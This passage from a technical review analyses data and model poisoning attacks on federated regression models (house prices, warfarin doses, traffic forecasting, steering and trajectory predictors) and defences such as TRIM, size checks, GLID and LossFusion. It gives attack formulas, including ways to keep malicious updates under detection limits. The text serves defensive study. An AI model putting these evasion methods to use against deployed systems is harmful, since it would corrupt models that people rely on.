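where $\theta_0$ is the model without poisoning. If the poisoned line already passes above the clean line at $x$, the attacker raises $y$ further, which pulls the line up further. Left to run, this should push $y$ to the edge of the permitted range. A second, much faster attack goes there directly. It draws inputs from a normal distribution that matches the training data, then rounds the inputs and the output to 0 or 1. On a dataset of house prices this took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds or more for the full optimisation, and it was usually somewhat less damaging.

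Adjusting $y$ as well made the attack much stronger on the house prices. With a fifth of the training data poisoned, the attack adapted from classifiers gave LASSO, a type of linear model, a mean squared error of 0.054. The best attack that also adjusted $y$ gave 0.369, 6.83 times as much. Since all prices lie between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every house would give an error of at most 0.25, which is lower than the poisoned model's. Across all the experiments, the largest increase over the clean model was a factor of 155.7. The attacks did much less damage on a set of loans that a linear model fitted poorly even before poisoning.

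Jagielski and colleagues also expressed the errors as changes in predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. With 20% poisoned data, half of the patients' predicted doses changed by about 139% or more, and a tenth changed by about 359% or more. (Their text calls these figures averages, but their table lists them as quantiles.) With 8% poisoned data, half of the doses still changed by 75% or more.

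### TRIM

Standard methods from robust statistics, which look for outliers, worked poorly against this attack. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, made one poisoned model 3.28 times worse than with no defence. The false examples lie inside the normal range of the data, so they look like outliers only when compared with the correct line, which the attack has displaced.

The defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed, TRIM, searches for the line and the outliers together. Suppose there are $n$ clean examples and $p$ false ones:

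1. Fit a model to $n$ examples picked at random.
2. Compute the error of this model on all $n + p$ examples, and keep the $n$ with the smallest errors.
3. Fit a new model to those, and repeat until the loss stops changing.

A short argument shows why the best possible result of this search can't be too bad. The clean data is itself one of the subsets of size $n$, so the best subset has a loss no higher than the clean data's own loss, $L$. At most $p$ of its examples are false, so at least $n - p$ are clean. Even if those clean examples accounted for all of the loss, their average error would be at most

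$$\frac{n}{n-p}\,L$$

The factor is 1.25 with one false example for every five clean ones, and 1.33 at the highest poisoning rate in the experiments, where false examples make up 20% of the combined data.

The guarantee has gaps. TRIM may stop at a solution that isn't the best one, and the server has to know $p$. The bound also covers only the clean examples that TRIM keeps, and because squared error has no upper limit, the error on the rest could in principle be arbitrarily large. In practice TRIM did far better than the bound, and for the two most popular types of linear model its error was never more than 1% above that of the clean model.

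A federated server can't use TRIM because it never sees the training examples and so can't compute their errors. Each client could run it on its own data, but a malicious client has no reason to. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found that most work on data poisoning still concerned classification, although regression models help to set medication doses and manage power supplies. They contributed another attack and a defence that they evaluated on 26 datasets, again for ordinary rather than federated training.

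### Poisoning a steering model through its data

In October 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues applied data poisoning to federated driving models in *Bandit-based data poisoning attack against federated learning for autonomous driving models*. Their attack, ATT_FLAV, reduces the accuracy of a model that predicts steering angles. They mention brake control as a similar task but work through only steering.

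The malicious client in ATT_FLAV doesn't need to know how the server or the other clients work. In each round it poisons one region of the label range, such as sharp left turns. It chooses the region with AR-UCB, a bandit algorithm, which is a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. AR-UCB favors regions where earlier attacks worked well but also tries regions it has rarely tested. The feedback presumably comes from the global model, which every client receives and can test. Wang and colleagues report that ATT_FLAV does more damage than the existing attacks they compared it with.

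They argue that attacks on classifiers don't carry over to such tasks. A steering model outputs a continuous value from a nonlinear function that changes every round, so even a small attack can disturb outputs across the whole range and stop being stealthy. The argument is partly right, because small changes in a classifier's internal scores can leave its answer unchanged, whereas every small change in a regression model's output affects its error. But that also makes an untargeted attack easier, since the attacker wants the error to rise. The claim is also too broad if it includes model poisoning, since attacks such as "A Little Is Enough" don't depend on what the model predicts. Jagielski and colleagues had already found a replacement for label flipping.

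### Forecasting phone traffic, and a limit on update size

Zheng and Li (2022), in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, had applied model poisoning to federated regression a year earlier. The model uses a mobile base station's recent and periodic past traffic to forecast how much traffic it will carry at the next time step. Zheng and Li used Telecom Italia's records of text messages, calls and internet use. They took 100 cells from Milan and 100 from the Trentino region, treated each cell as a client, and kept the last seven days for testing. Twenty of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each of the 100 training rounds.

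Their malicious clients don't communicate with one another and know only their own data and the global models. In each round, a malicious client does the following:

1. It starts from the previous round's global model, which reverses the server's last step.
2. It trains this model on its own data to make the error larger, at a tenth of the usual learning rate, because faster training can make the parameters explode.
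3. It multiplies the resulting update by a factor, usually 1,000.

The malicious clients all begin by reversing the same step, so they push in similar directions without having to coordinate. On Milan's internet traffic, the mean squared error under plain averaging rose from 0.11 to 35 million. Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the median didn't prevent increases of this kind. Under the median, the mean squared error was 3.8 million but the mean absolute error was only 152, so a minority of enormous errors must account for most of the squared error.

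A crude thousandfold update gets past rules built to stop it because clients are selected at random. Ten clients drawn from 100 include two malicious ones on average, and Zheng and Li set the robust rules to tolerate two. But about 32% of draws include three or more. If three malicious clients push a parameter the same way, a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end still includes one of theirs. According to Zheng and Li, the chance that at least one of the 100 rounds includes five or more malicious clients is over 90%, and one such round can do unlimited damage to a regression model with no bound on its output.

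They also claim that the median fails with high probability however many clients the server selects. That can't be right, because if all 100 took part in every round, the malicious share would always be 20%, which is not a majority. A server that relies on robust aggregation should therefore select many clients per round, or assume that the malicious share in a round can be larger than the overall share.

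What did help was a check on size. The server measures the length of every update and raises an alarm if the longest exceeds 40 times the median length, or exceeds the median by 400 times the typical deviation. These limits are very loose, because Zheng and Li chose them so that training without attackers would never trigger an alarm. An attacker who wants to pass must still give up the factor of 1,000. In the experiments, the malicious clients limited their updates to at most about ten times the length of the last global update, with some randomness so that the server couldn't look for a fixed ratio. The mean squared errors for Milan, with plain averaging where no robust rule is named, were:

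| Traffic | No attack | Attack, Multi-Krum | Attack, size check | Attack, size check and Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.374 | 890,000 | 0.493 | 0.434 |
| Calls | 0.078 | 14,247 | 0.341 | 0.082 |
| Internet | 0.110 | 140 million | 0.156 | 0.116 |

With both defences, the attack raised the error by 5% to 16%. Adding Multi-Krum to the size check didn't always help. On Trentino's text messages, the error was 2.23 without an attack. Under attack, it was 3.14 with the size check alone and 4.25 with both, possibly because Multi-Krum also discarded useful honest updates.

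The error therefore grew by a factor of many millions only when the attack sent updates that even a very loose length limit would catch. The attack that stayed within the limit still raised the error by tens of percent, or by a factor of about four in the worst case for Milan.

### Fake base stations

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, objected that attackers can't easily take over a real base station. Their attacker instead sets up fake stations, using cheap devices or emulators, and enters them in the training. They call this fake traffic injection (FTI), although the fake stations need no traffic data, only the current global model $w_t$ and a fixed base model $w_{\text{base}}$. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or any honest update. An operator might not let unknown stations join, however,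 since it presumably has a list of the ones it owns.

Each fake station sends

$$w_t + \eta\,(w_{\text{base}} - w_t)$$

This is the scaled replacement formula from the 2018 backdoor attack, with the base model as the model the attacker wants to install. Zhang and colleagues say only that the base model is "predefined". It is probably the initial global model, since the attacker knows that model. If so, the attacker is using the fake stations to try to undo the training.

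They describe the choice of $\eta$ as an optimisation. Starting with $\eta = 10$, the fake station computes its update and measures how far it lies from the global model. It raises $\eta$ if the distance has grown since the last try and lowers it otherwise, halving the step each time. But that distance is $\eta$ times the distance between the base model and the global model, so raising $\eta$ always increases it. The search therefore never lowers $\eta$, which goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and approaches 20. The search also doesn't account for the risk of detection.

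If a fifth of the stations are fake and the honest ones stay close to $w_t$, this attack moves a plain average $0.2\eta$ of the way towards the base model. At $\eta = 10$ that is twice the full distance, so the global model ends up as far from the base model as it started, but on the opposite side. At $\eta = 20$ it ends up three times as far away as it started, and each further round triples the distance again. After ten rounds the distance has grown by a factor of about 59,000.

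Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Milan's internet traffic with 100 randomly chosen stations, 20% fake stations and a starting $\eta$ of 10. They capped all reported errors at 100. The mean absolute errors were:

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Zheng and Li's attack | FTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.211 | 0.698 | 100 (cap) |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.217 | 100 (cap) |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.239 | 100 (cap) |
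| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 | 100 (cap) |
| FLTrust | 0.242 | 3.182 | 100 (cap) |
| GLID | 0.211 | 0.212 | 72.4 |

Three other defences also reached the cap under FTI. Zheng and Li's attack hardly affected the median here, although it had ruined the median in their own experiments. This is probably because every station takes part in every round in the system Zhang and colleagues describe, so random selection can't give the attackers a larger share of a round.

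Under the median, the error depended heavily on the share of fake stations. It was 0.229 with 5% and 0.258 with 10%, but hit the cap with 20%. The size of $\eta$ can't explain this, because a median ignores how far away an extreme value is. If the fake stations all lie on the same side of the honest ones, a 20% share moves the median to about the 62nd percentile of the honest values. This shift is small, but it occurs in every parameter and every round, always toward the base model, so the global model should gradually come to resemble the base model. An untrained model would hardly have an error above 100 when a trained one has an error of 0.2, so either the base model was much worse than an untrained one or the honest training became unstable. Zhang and colleagues don't explain which.

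Their own defence, global-local inconsistency detection (GLID), treats each parameter separately. It estimates a lower and an upper percentile from the spread of the clients' values, ignores values outside them, and averages the rest with more weight on those near the mean. By default the limits lie three standard deviations from the mean, which can't exclude a fifth of the stations acting together. If 80 honest stations send 0 and 20 fake ones send $a$, the mean is $0.2a$ and the fake values inflate the standard deviation to $0.4a$, so they are exactly two standard deviations from the mean, however large $a$ is. The weighting still reduces their effect on the average, from $0.2a$ under a plain average to about $0.06a$. Against the five other attacks, GLID kept the error at 0.211 or 0.212, but with the ordinary median the error never exceeded 0.217 either.

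Some of these figures are inconsistent. For GLID under FTI, Zhang and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 72.4 and a mean squared error of 27.5. These can't both be right for the same predictions on the same scale, because the mean squared error is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is over 5,200 here. The same problem affects several other results for damaged models, but not the results without an attack. The models probably did fail, but these figures don't reliably show how badly.

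The defences may also have been weaker than the originals. Two older attacks, with updates scaled up a thousandfold, drove both Krum and FLTrust to the cap. FLTrust should be immune to scaling because it shrinks every update to the length of the server's own, and Krum should discard distant updates when 80% of the clients are honest. Zhang and colleagues describe their FLTrust as comparing whole models rather than updates, and they don't mention rescaling. A version without rescaling would be much easier to attack.

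### Whether the fake stations are stealthy

Zhang and colleagues write that the server can't tell the fake updates from honest ones, but they measure only the forecast error. They don't report a detection rate, a false alarm rate, or how fake and honest updates compare in length or direction. Their evidence for stealth is that the error rose under the aggregation rules they tried, but an aggregation rule can fail even when the update looks abnormal, as GLID's three-standard-deviation limit shows.

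The formula suggests that the fake updates are conspicuous. At $\eta$ = 10, a fake update is ten times as long as the distance between the global model and the base model. If training has made that distance ten times the length of a typical honest update, the fake update is 100 times as long as an honest one, or 200 times at $\eta$ = 20. Zheng and Li's size check, with its generous limit of 40 times the median, would flag both. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack from that paper but did not include the size check among their defences. The fake stations also all send the same model, because the formula contains nothing that differs between them. An attacker could disguise that with a little noise, but shortening the updates would weaken the attack.

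The damage would be even easier to notice. A traffic forecast covers only the next time step, so the operator can soon compare it with the true value. The operator might attribute a rise in the mean error from 0.211 to 0.258 to ordinary variation but would not overlook an error of 100, which makes 10% fake stations the more worrying case in practice. With a starting $\eta$ of 1 and 20% fake stations, the error under the median was 0.501, more than double the normal level. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raising $\eta$ also raises the risk of detection, but they didn't measure that risk or give the attacker a way to limit it. In FLStealth, published the same year, Garg and colleagues made closeness to an honest model part of what the attacker optimises.

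## 2024: the design of FLStealth, an attack that stays close to an honest model

An FLStealth client first computes the model it would have sent as an honest participant, then looks for a more harmful model close to it. Garg and colleagues proposed the attack for federated regression in general, not only trajectory prediction.

### Two models from one global model

In each round that it joins, a malicious client trains two models:

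1. It trains one copy of the global model on its own data, as an honest client would. The result is the honest model, $\theta_H$.
2. It trains a second copy of the same global model with a different loss, which rewards bad predictions and penalises distance from $\theta_H$. The result is the malicious model, $\theta_B$, which it sends to the server.

The loss for the malicious model is

$$-\kappa\,\ell(x, y; \theta_B) + \mathrm{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B)$$

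Here $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss. For the trajectory predictor, it adds up the absolute errors in the three coordinates of each point and averages these sums over the 17 points of the path. Because of the minus sign, training increases these errors. The second term, a mean squared error (MSE), is the average squared difference between the parameters of the two models, rather than between predictions and true values as is usual in regression. With $d$ parameters, it equals $\lVert \theta_B - \theta_H \rVert^2 / d$.

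The constant $\kappa$ sets how much distance from the honest model the attacker accepts for a given amount of damage. At $\kappa = 0$, the best malicious model is the honest model, so there is no attack. As $\kappa$ grows, the distance penalty matters less and the attack approaches plain gradient ascent, in which the client trains its model to be as wrong as possible, regardless of distance.

The client needs only what every client has, so it can do without the other clients' updates, the aggregation rule and the server's validation set. Garg and colleagues allow malicious clients to collude, but the formula doesn't use collusion, so one hacked car could run the attack alone. It would have to guess $\kappa$, though. Min-Max uses known honest updates to calculate how far it can deviate, but a lone FLStealth client has no other clients' updates to compare against, so it can't tell in advance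 which value would pass.

Because the malicious clients work alone, each also stays close to a different honest model, so their updates aren't identical. FLStealth therefore loses an advantage against Krum, which favours identical updates, but a server can't detect the attack just by looking for duplicates.

### Why a κ of one billionth is not negligible

Garg and colleagues set $\kappa$ to $10^{-9}$. They explain that the squared difference between the two models is usually much smaller than the prediction loss, so a larger $\kappa$ would make the penalty negligible. They don't analyze the formula further. The calculations below are this report's own and use only the formula and the settings they report.

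At a minimum, the gradients of the two terms cancel. The first term has the gradient $-\kappa \nabla\ell(\theta_B)$ and the second has $\tfrac{2}{d}(\theta_B - \theta_H)$. Setting their sum to zero gives

$$\theta_B = \theta_H + \frac{\kappa d}{2}\,\nabla \ell(\theta_B)$$

The malicious model is therefore the honest model plus one uphill step on the loss, with step size $\kappa d/2$. Garg and colleagues don't give $d$, the number of parameters, but their network is MobileNet-V3, a compact image network, with three new output layers, so a few million is a fair guess. If $d$ is 4 million, the step size is $10^{-9}$ × 4,000,000 / 2 = 0.002. Honest clients train with a learning rate of 0.001, though the comparison is loose because their optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradients. So $\kappa$ looks tiny mainly because the penalty is averaged over millions of parameters.

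$\kappa$ alone is therefore a poor measure of how aggressive an attack is. On a model with 400 million parameters, the same $10^{-9}$ would give a step size of 0.2. Measuring the path in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the loss by 100, which would have the same effect as multiplying $\kappa$ by 100. Anyone who reuses the attack as a benchmark on another model would have to retune $\kappa$ for the comparison to mean much.

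### The trade-off with one parameter

The formula contains the gradient at the malicious model, which changes as the attacker moves, so it doesn't give the malicious model directly. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ is simple enough to solve. Suppose the best value is 1, the loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$, the global model is at 2.0, and honest training brings it to 1.1. The attacker minimises

$$-\kappa(\theta - 1)^2 + (\theta - 1.1)^2$$

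For $\kappa$ below 1, the minimum lies where

$$\theta_B - 1 = \frac{0.1}{1 - \kappa}$$

The honest model's remaining error is 0.1, so the attack multiplies this error by $1/(1-\kappa)$:

| κ | Malicious model | Distance from honest model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No minimum | No limit | No limit |

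At $\kappa = 0.5$, the malicious model has four times the honest model's loss but is still much better than the global model that the client received. Averaging it in would improve the global model slightly less than an honest update would. The client sends a model worse than the one it received only when $\kappa$ exceeds 0.9. This threshold is lower late in training, because the global model is already nearly as good as the honest one. If the global model's loss were 1.15, any $\kappa$ above a third would do harm.

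Plain gradient ascent starts at 2.0 and moves up, away from the best value, so its update points in the opposite direction to the honest one. FLTrust scores updates by their direction, so it would give that update no weight and the FLStealth update at $\kappa = 0.5$ full weight.

The table also shows that the useful range is narrow. Up to about 0.9, the attack only undoes some of the round's progress. At 1, the penalty no longer limits how far the model moves. The loss then curves upward at least as steeply as the penalty, so each further step adds at least as much to the loss as to the penalty.

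A real network has millions of parameters, and its loss usually curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. As long as the loss is roughly quadratic near the honest model, the same rule applies separately along each direction of curvature. The penalty limits how far the attack moves the model along a direction if the second derivative of the loss there is below $2/(\kappa d)$, which is 500 with the illustrative 4 million parameters. The honest model's error would grow by 11% along a direction with a second derivative of 50, and tenfold at 450. Above 500, the attack's objective has no minimum.

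A malicious model can stay close to the honest one and still do serious harm, perhaps because it barely moves in most directions but moves far in a few sensitive ones. Garg and colleagues don't report second derivatives, so it's hard to know whether their $\kappa$ was above or below the limit.

### Several layers can outgrow the penalty

In the quadratic example, a small enough $\kappa$ always keeps the model in place. This is not true for a model with several layers, so the example makes the penalty look safer than it is.

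Take a model that multiplies its input by three weights, one after another. The input and the correct output are both 1, and the honest model has all three weights at 1. If the attacker raises all three to $w$, the prediction is $w^3$, the absolute error is $w^3 - 1$, and the average squared change in the weights is $(w - 1)^2$. The attacker minimises

$$-\kappa\,(w^3 - 1) + (w - 1)^2$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the attacker's loss has a local minimum at $w \approx 1.225$, where the prediction is 1.84 instead of 1. As $w$ increases from there, the loss rises until $w$ reaches about 5.44. After that, the cubic term grows faster than the squared term, and the loss falls without limit. With $\kappa$ above one sixth, there is no local minimum.

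The trajectory predictor of Garg and colleagues has the same structure in its three output layers, with ReLU functions between them and nothing after the last. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Garg and colleagues describe the raw outputs as lying between 0 and 1, but nothing in the layers they list enforces this. Ignoring the constant offsets, multiplying all the weights in these layers by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^3$, while the penalty grows only like $s^2$. The attacker's loss therefore has no overall minimum, however small $\kappa$ is. The penalty can keep the malicious model around a local minimum near the honest model, but it can't stop the malicious model from moving further away once it has left that region.

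A small $\kappa$ and a short training run should keep the model in that valley for a single round. But each round the penalty measures distance from a new honest model, which the client trained from an already damaged global model. Suppose earlier rounds have pushed the three weights up, and honest training has only brought them back to 2. With the same $\kappa$ of 0.1, the attacker now minimises $-0.1(w^3 - 1) + (w - 2)^2$, which has no local minimum. In this example, once the honest weights exceed about 1.67, the penalty can no longer stop the attacker's weights from growing without limit, even though the attack's settings haven't changed. This could help explain why the damage in the experiments ranged from barely measurable to astronomical.

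### Thirty short steps

The analysis so far describes the result of training until the loss stops falling. Garg and colleagues trained the malicious model for 15 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001. Each client had 60 images per round, or two batches at their batch size of 32. If the attacker used the same batch size, the malicious model took 30 training steps. An honest model took six steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

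Those 30 steps would barely change the model under ordinary gradient descent, because each would move it by only 0.0001 × $10^{-9}$ = $10^{-13}$ times the gradient of the prediction loss. The attacker presumably used Adam as well, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. Each step can then change a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, even when $\kappa$ is tiny. Over a whole round, each parameter can change by up to about 0.003 in the malicious model and about 0.006 in the honest one.

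So at these settings a malicious update can't be unusually long, with or without the penalty. The low learning rate may explain much of the stealth, and removing the penalty while keeping the 30 short steps would show how much. Garg and colleagues compared FLStealth with gradient ascent, but they don't say what learning rate they used for gradient ascent.

Adam also adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator of its update. With $\kappa$ at $10^{-9}$, many of the gradients in this attack are probably smaller than this constant, which would shorten the steps further and leave the malicious model nearer to the global model than the formula implies. Two faithful implementations of the formula could therefore produce quite different attacks, so it would be good to see the code.

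### Close to one honest model, but not to all of them

A server that compares clients has no access to the attacker's honest model. It can measure only how far the malicious update is from the other clients' updates, and the honest model was already some distance from those.

Suppose again that honest updates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, so that a typical one lies $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their mean. "A Little Is Enough" starts from an estimate of that mean, so it can move $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ before its update is farther from the mean than a typical honest one. An FLStealth client starts from its own honest model, which is typically already that far away. Any deviation in a direction unrelated to the model's offset from the mean takes it farther out than a typical honest client.

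Small deviations, however, add little to the attacker's distance from other models, because distances at right angles add up as squares. If the attacker moves half of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ away from its honest model, its distance from the mean grows by only 12%, and its distance from another honest client by 6%. If it moves the full $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, the increases are 41% and 22%. In a real fleet, honest clients' distances from the mean probably vary by more than 12%, so the smaller deviation could easily go unnoticed. But if the attacker drives on unusual roads, its honest model may already be an outlier, and staying close to that model would not hide the attack. Garg and colleagues divided their images among the clients at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so this problem was unlikely to appear in their experiments.

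The penalty also doesn't depend on how the attacker distributes a change across the parameters. Changing each of 4 million parameters by 0.001 adds the same penalty as changing one of them by 2. As the formula for $\theta_B$ shows, the parameters with the steepest gradients move furthest, and a coordinate-wise rule such as the trimmed mean might discard the most extreme of these changes.

### What FLStealth takes from earlier attacks

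Both parts of the FLStealth loss predate the attack. The first is gradient ascent, which *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) had already combined with a limit on distance. In their projected gradient ascent, the attacker trains the global model to raise the loss on honest data, then shrinks the update if it is longer than the average honest update the attacker knows. The attacker then searches for the scaling factor that moves the aggregated update furthest under the server's aggregation rule. This attack requires knowledge of that rule, but FLStealth does not.

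Such a hard limit holds however steep the loss is, so it doesn't have the problem with several layers. But it restricts only the update's length, not its direction. If an update points uphill, exactly opposite to an honest update of the same length, the resulting model is twice as far from the honest model as the global model is. The FLStealth penalty discourages such a reversal because it measures distance from the honestly trained model rather than from the global model.

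The second half, a penalty for looking unusual, comes from targeted attacks such as constrain-and-scale. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that a simpler method works better against detectors that check only the size of an update. The attacker trains without a penalty, then scales the update to the largest size that passes. This suggests that a penalty is mainly useful to an attacker who doesn't know the size limit or who faces a more complicated test.

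Bhagoji and colleagues penalised the distance from the average of the other clients' updates in the previous round. A client that joins every round can work out this average from successive global models. Because the distance isn't squared, the penalty pulls the model back equally hard at every distance. If the attack's pull is weaker than that, the model doesn't move away at all, and if it is stronger, the penalty never stops the model from moving further away. A squared penalty allows at least a small deviation under any pull and resists more as the distance grows.

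When the attacker's objective included both this penalty and the ordinary training loss, the malicious update came within 10 percentage points of the comparison model's accuracy in 10 of 15 rounds, whereas the version without them never did. FLStealth is meant to raise the ordinary training loss, so it can't also minimize it, and it has no other term that would help it pass a test on the server validation set. The attacker can only lower $\kappa$, which weakens the whole attack.

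For their backdoor attack, Baruch and colleagues used a penalty that divides each parameter's change by $z$ standard deviations of the honest values and squares the result. A change smaller than $z$ standard deviations adds less than 1 to the penalty, and larger changes quickly add much more. They then moved any parameter still outside this range back to its edge. This method fits the honest spread much better than the FLStealth penalty, which treats all parameters alike, but it requires an estimate of the spread from several clients.

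The training method FedProx also uses a penalty of this kind, applied to every honest client for moving away from the global model, to limit the loss of accuracy when clients have different data. *DarkFed* (2024), a backdoor attack published in the same month as FLStealth, takes this penalty from FedProx but applies it only to the malicious clients, to keep their updates at a moderate length. It adds another penalty to make those updates resemble honest ones.

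| Attack | What it stays close to | How it limits the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | Nothing | No limit |
| Projected gradient ascent (*Back to the Drawing Board*) | The global model | Maximum length |
| Constrain-and-scale (*How To Backdoor Federated Learning*) | Whatever the detector treats as normal | Penalty matched to the detector |
| Stealth penalty (Bhagoji and colleagues) | The other clients' previous average update | Unsquared penalty |
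| Backdoor version of "A Little Is Enough" (Baruch and colleagues) | The estimated honest mean | Squared penalty scaled to the honest spread, then a hard limit |
| FLStealth (Garg and colleagues) | The attacker's own honest model | Squared penalty, equal for all parameters |

Unlike these attacks, FLStealth stays close to an honest model that the malicious client trains itself. A client can always train such a model, so it can estimate what a normal update looks like in the current round without any information about the other clients. Garg and colleagues combined this with an untargeted aim and applied it to regression, though the formula would also work for a classifier. They don't describe multiplying the update before sending it, which the backdoor attacks do so that their changes survive averaging. With ten clients in a round and a plain average, only a tenth of one client's deviation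 reaches the global model, so a lone attacker has to rely on directions in which small parameter changes have a large effect, and on repeating the attack over many rounds.

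## 2024: what FLStealth did to a trajectory predictor under eight defences

Garg and colleagues tested FLStealth on a simulated fleet of 40 cars, four of them malicious. When the server simply averaged the models, the global model's test error rose to 342 billion, from about 3. Two of the eight defences kept the error near 3, and two others let it rise by between one and two. Under the remaining four, it was at least 42 and as much as 2 billion. These figures are averages over ten training runs, so a single ruined run could explain almost any of the increases.

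### The simulated fleet

The images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of driving scenes recorded over two years in 14 European countries. Garg and colleagues removed incomplete and faulty frames from its 100,000 single frames, which left about 80,000. The model had to predict the car's path from one camera image. The car's satellite and motion sensors had recorded where it went next, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Each recorded path became 17 points in three dimensions, 5 metres apart for the first 40 metres and further apart after that.

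The predictor was a MobileNet-V3 network that outputs all 17 points. Its L1 loss adds the errors in the three coordinates of each point and averages the sums over the points. Plain averaging without an attack gave a loss of 3.114, which means an error of about one metre per coordinate. The average displacement error would be between 1.8 and 3.1 metres.

The training set had 72,000 images, divided at random so that each of the 40 clients got 60 new ones in each of the 30 rounds. The images changed every round because a real car may not have room to store old ones. The server picked 10 clients at random each round, so about three quarters of the training images went unused in any one run. On average, a round included one of the four malicious clients, but it could include none or all of them.

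Garg and colleagues measured damage by the training score, which is the global model's test loss averaged over the last 10 rounds. They ran every combination of attack and defence 10 times and reported the mean score, without standard deviations, ranges or medians.

### Three defences that test models, and one that plots updates

Four of the eight defences are Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. Three of the others test models on the server validation set, clean images that the server keeps for itself.

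Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) comes from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. It measures what each client does to the combined model:

1. The server aggregates all the updates and measures the loss of the result on its validation set.
2. For each client, it aggregates again without that client. The loss with the client minus the loss without it is the client's loss impact.
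3. It removes a fixed number of clients, those with the largest loss impact, and aggregates the rest.

LFR was originally tested on a simple digit classifier with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Combined with the trimmed mean, it reduced the error rate under attack from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. When it was combined with Krum, the error rate under attack was still 58%, compared with 14% without an attack. In a few cases LFR made the result slightly worse because it removed honest clients.

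Loss Defence tests each client's model by itself and removes those with the highest loss before averaging the rest. LossFusion, which Garg and colleagues introduced, runs LFR and Loss Defence separately and keeps whichever resulting global model has the lower loss on the validation set.

PCA Defence needs no validation data. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* to catch clients that had swapped the labels of one class for another. The server collects changes from many clients over many rounds, but only to the parameters connected to the output for the suspected class. It standardises these changes, reduces them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, and plots them. On two datasets of small images, the malicious clients formed a visibly separate cluster, even when they made up only 2% of all clients.

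Tolpegin and colleagues gave a plot but no rule for deciding which clients to exclude. Garg and colleagues excluded four clients per round but don't say how they chose them. They also don't say which parameters they used, a choice that needed explaining because a trajectory predictor has no output for a suspected class. Their results for PCA Defence therefore depend on details that a reader can't check.

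### The scores

| Defence | No attack | Label flipping | Gradient ascent | Model shuffling | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 3.114 | 7.924 | 250.489 | 4.402 | 342.3 billion |
| Krum | 3.564 | 3.381 | 3.518 | 3.456 | 5.423 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.460 | 3.446 | 3.450 | 3.447 | 4.685 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.158 | 4.015 | 7.552 | 3.178 | 3.263 million |
| FLTrust | 3.043 | 3.616 | 3.773 | 3.130 | 483.935 |
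| PCA Defence | 3.260 | 3.397 | 4.737 | 3.190 | 2.191 billion |
| LFR | 3.057 | 3.058 | 3.994 | 3.067 | 42.478 |
| Loss Defence | 3.027 | 3.071 | 3.102 | 4.437 | 3.025 |
| LossFusion | 2.990 | 3.043 | 3.030 | 3.013 | 3.086 |

FLStealth did more damage than the other attacks under every defence except Loss Defence. It was the only attack that raised the score under Krum and Multi-Krum, by 52% and 35% respectively. (The abstract mentions five untargeted attacks, but the results cover only these four.)

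Small differences in the table are probably due to chance. Under Krum, for example, the model scored 0.18 better with label flipping than without an attack, and it's hard to see why poisoned data would help. If chance can produce a gap of that size, LossFusion's rise from 2.990 to 3.086 under FLStealth may not be a real effect. The same goes for Loss Defence's small advantage over LossFusion, and for the slight advantage four of the defences have over plain averaging when nobody attacks. Krum's 3.564, 14% above plain averaging, is more likely to reflect a real loss of accuracy, since Krum discards nine of the ten models in every round.

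### What the other attacks did

For label flipping, the malicious clients multiplied the correct trajectories by −100, so a point 50 metres ahead became one 5 kilometres behind. Without a defence, this raised the score only to 7.924, probably because of the L1 loss. Its gradient depends on which side of the target a prediction lies, not on how far away it is, so a target 5 kilometres behind the car produces no larger a gradient than one 50 metres behind. With a squared loss, the same labels would have produced a much larger gradient.

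Model shuffling reorders the units inside a layer, together with their connections, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. But the server averages parameters by position, so it combines parameters from unrelated units. A shuffled model can therefore do well when tested alone and still make the averaged model worse. In the experiment, the attackers shuffled 100 random rows in the weight matrix of each linear layer.

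This was the only attack that got past Loss Defence, with a score of 4.437, about the same as with no defence. Loss Defence tests each model before averaging, when a shuffled model may perform normally. LFR tests the result after averaging, and it kept the score at 3.067.

When the server had no defence, FLStealth's score was over a billion times higher than gradient ascent's. This is odd, because FLStealth gains nothing by staying close to an honest model when there is no defence, and one would expect gradient ascent, which has no such restriction, to do at least as much harm.

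The most likely explanation is that FLStealth trained for longer, with 15 passes over the data. Garg and colleagues don't say how many passes gradient ascent made, but if it made only 3, like an honest client, the attack could have been much weaker as a result. The table therefore doesn't show how much of FLStealth's success comes from the distance penalty.

### What a mean of ten runs can hide

The table below assumes that nine of the ten runs under FLStealth scored exactly as they did without an attack, and gives the score that the tenth run would then need to produce the reported mean:

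| Defence | Reported mean | Score of one bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 4.685 | 16 |
| Krum | 5.423 | 22 |
| LFR | 42.478 | 397 |
| FLTrust | 483.935 | 4,812 |
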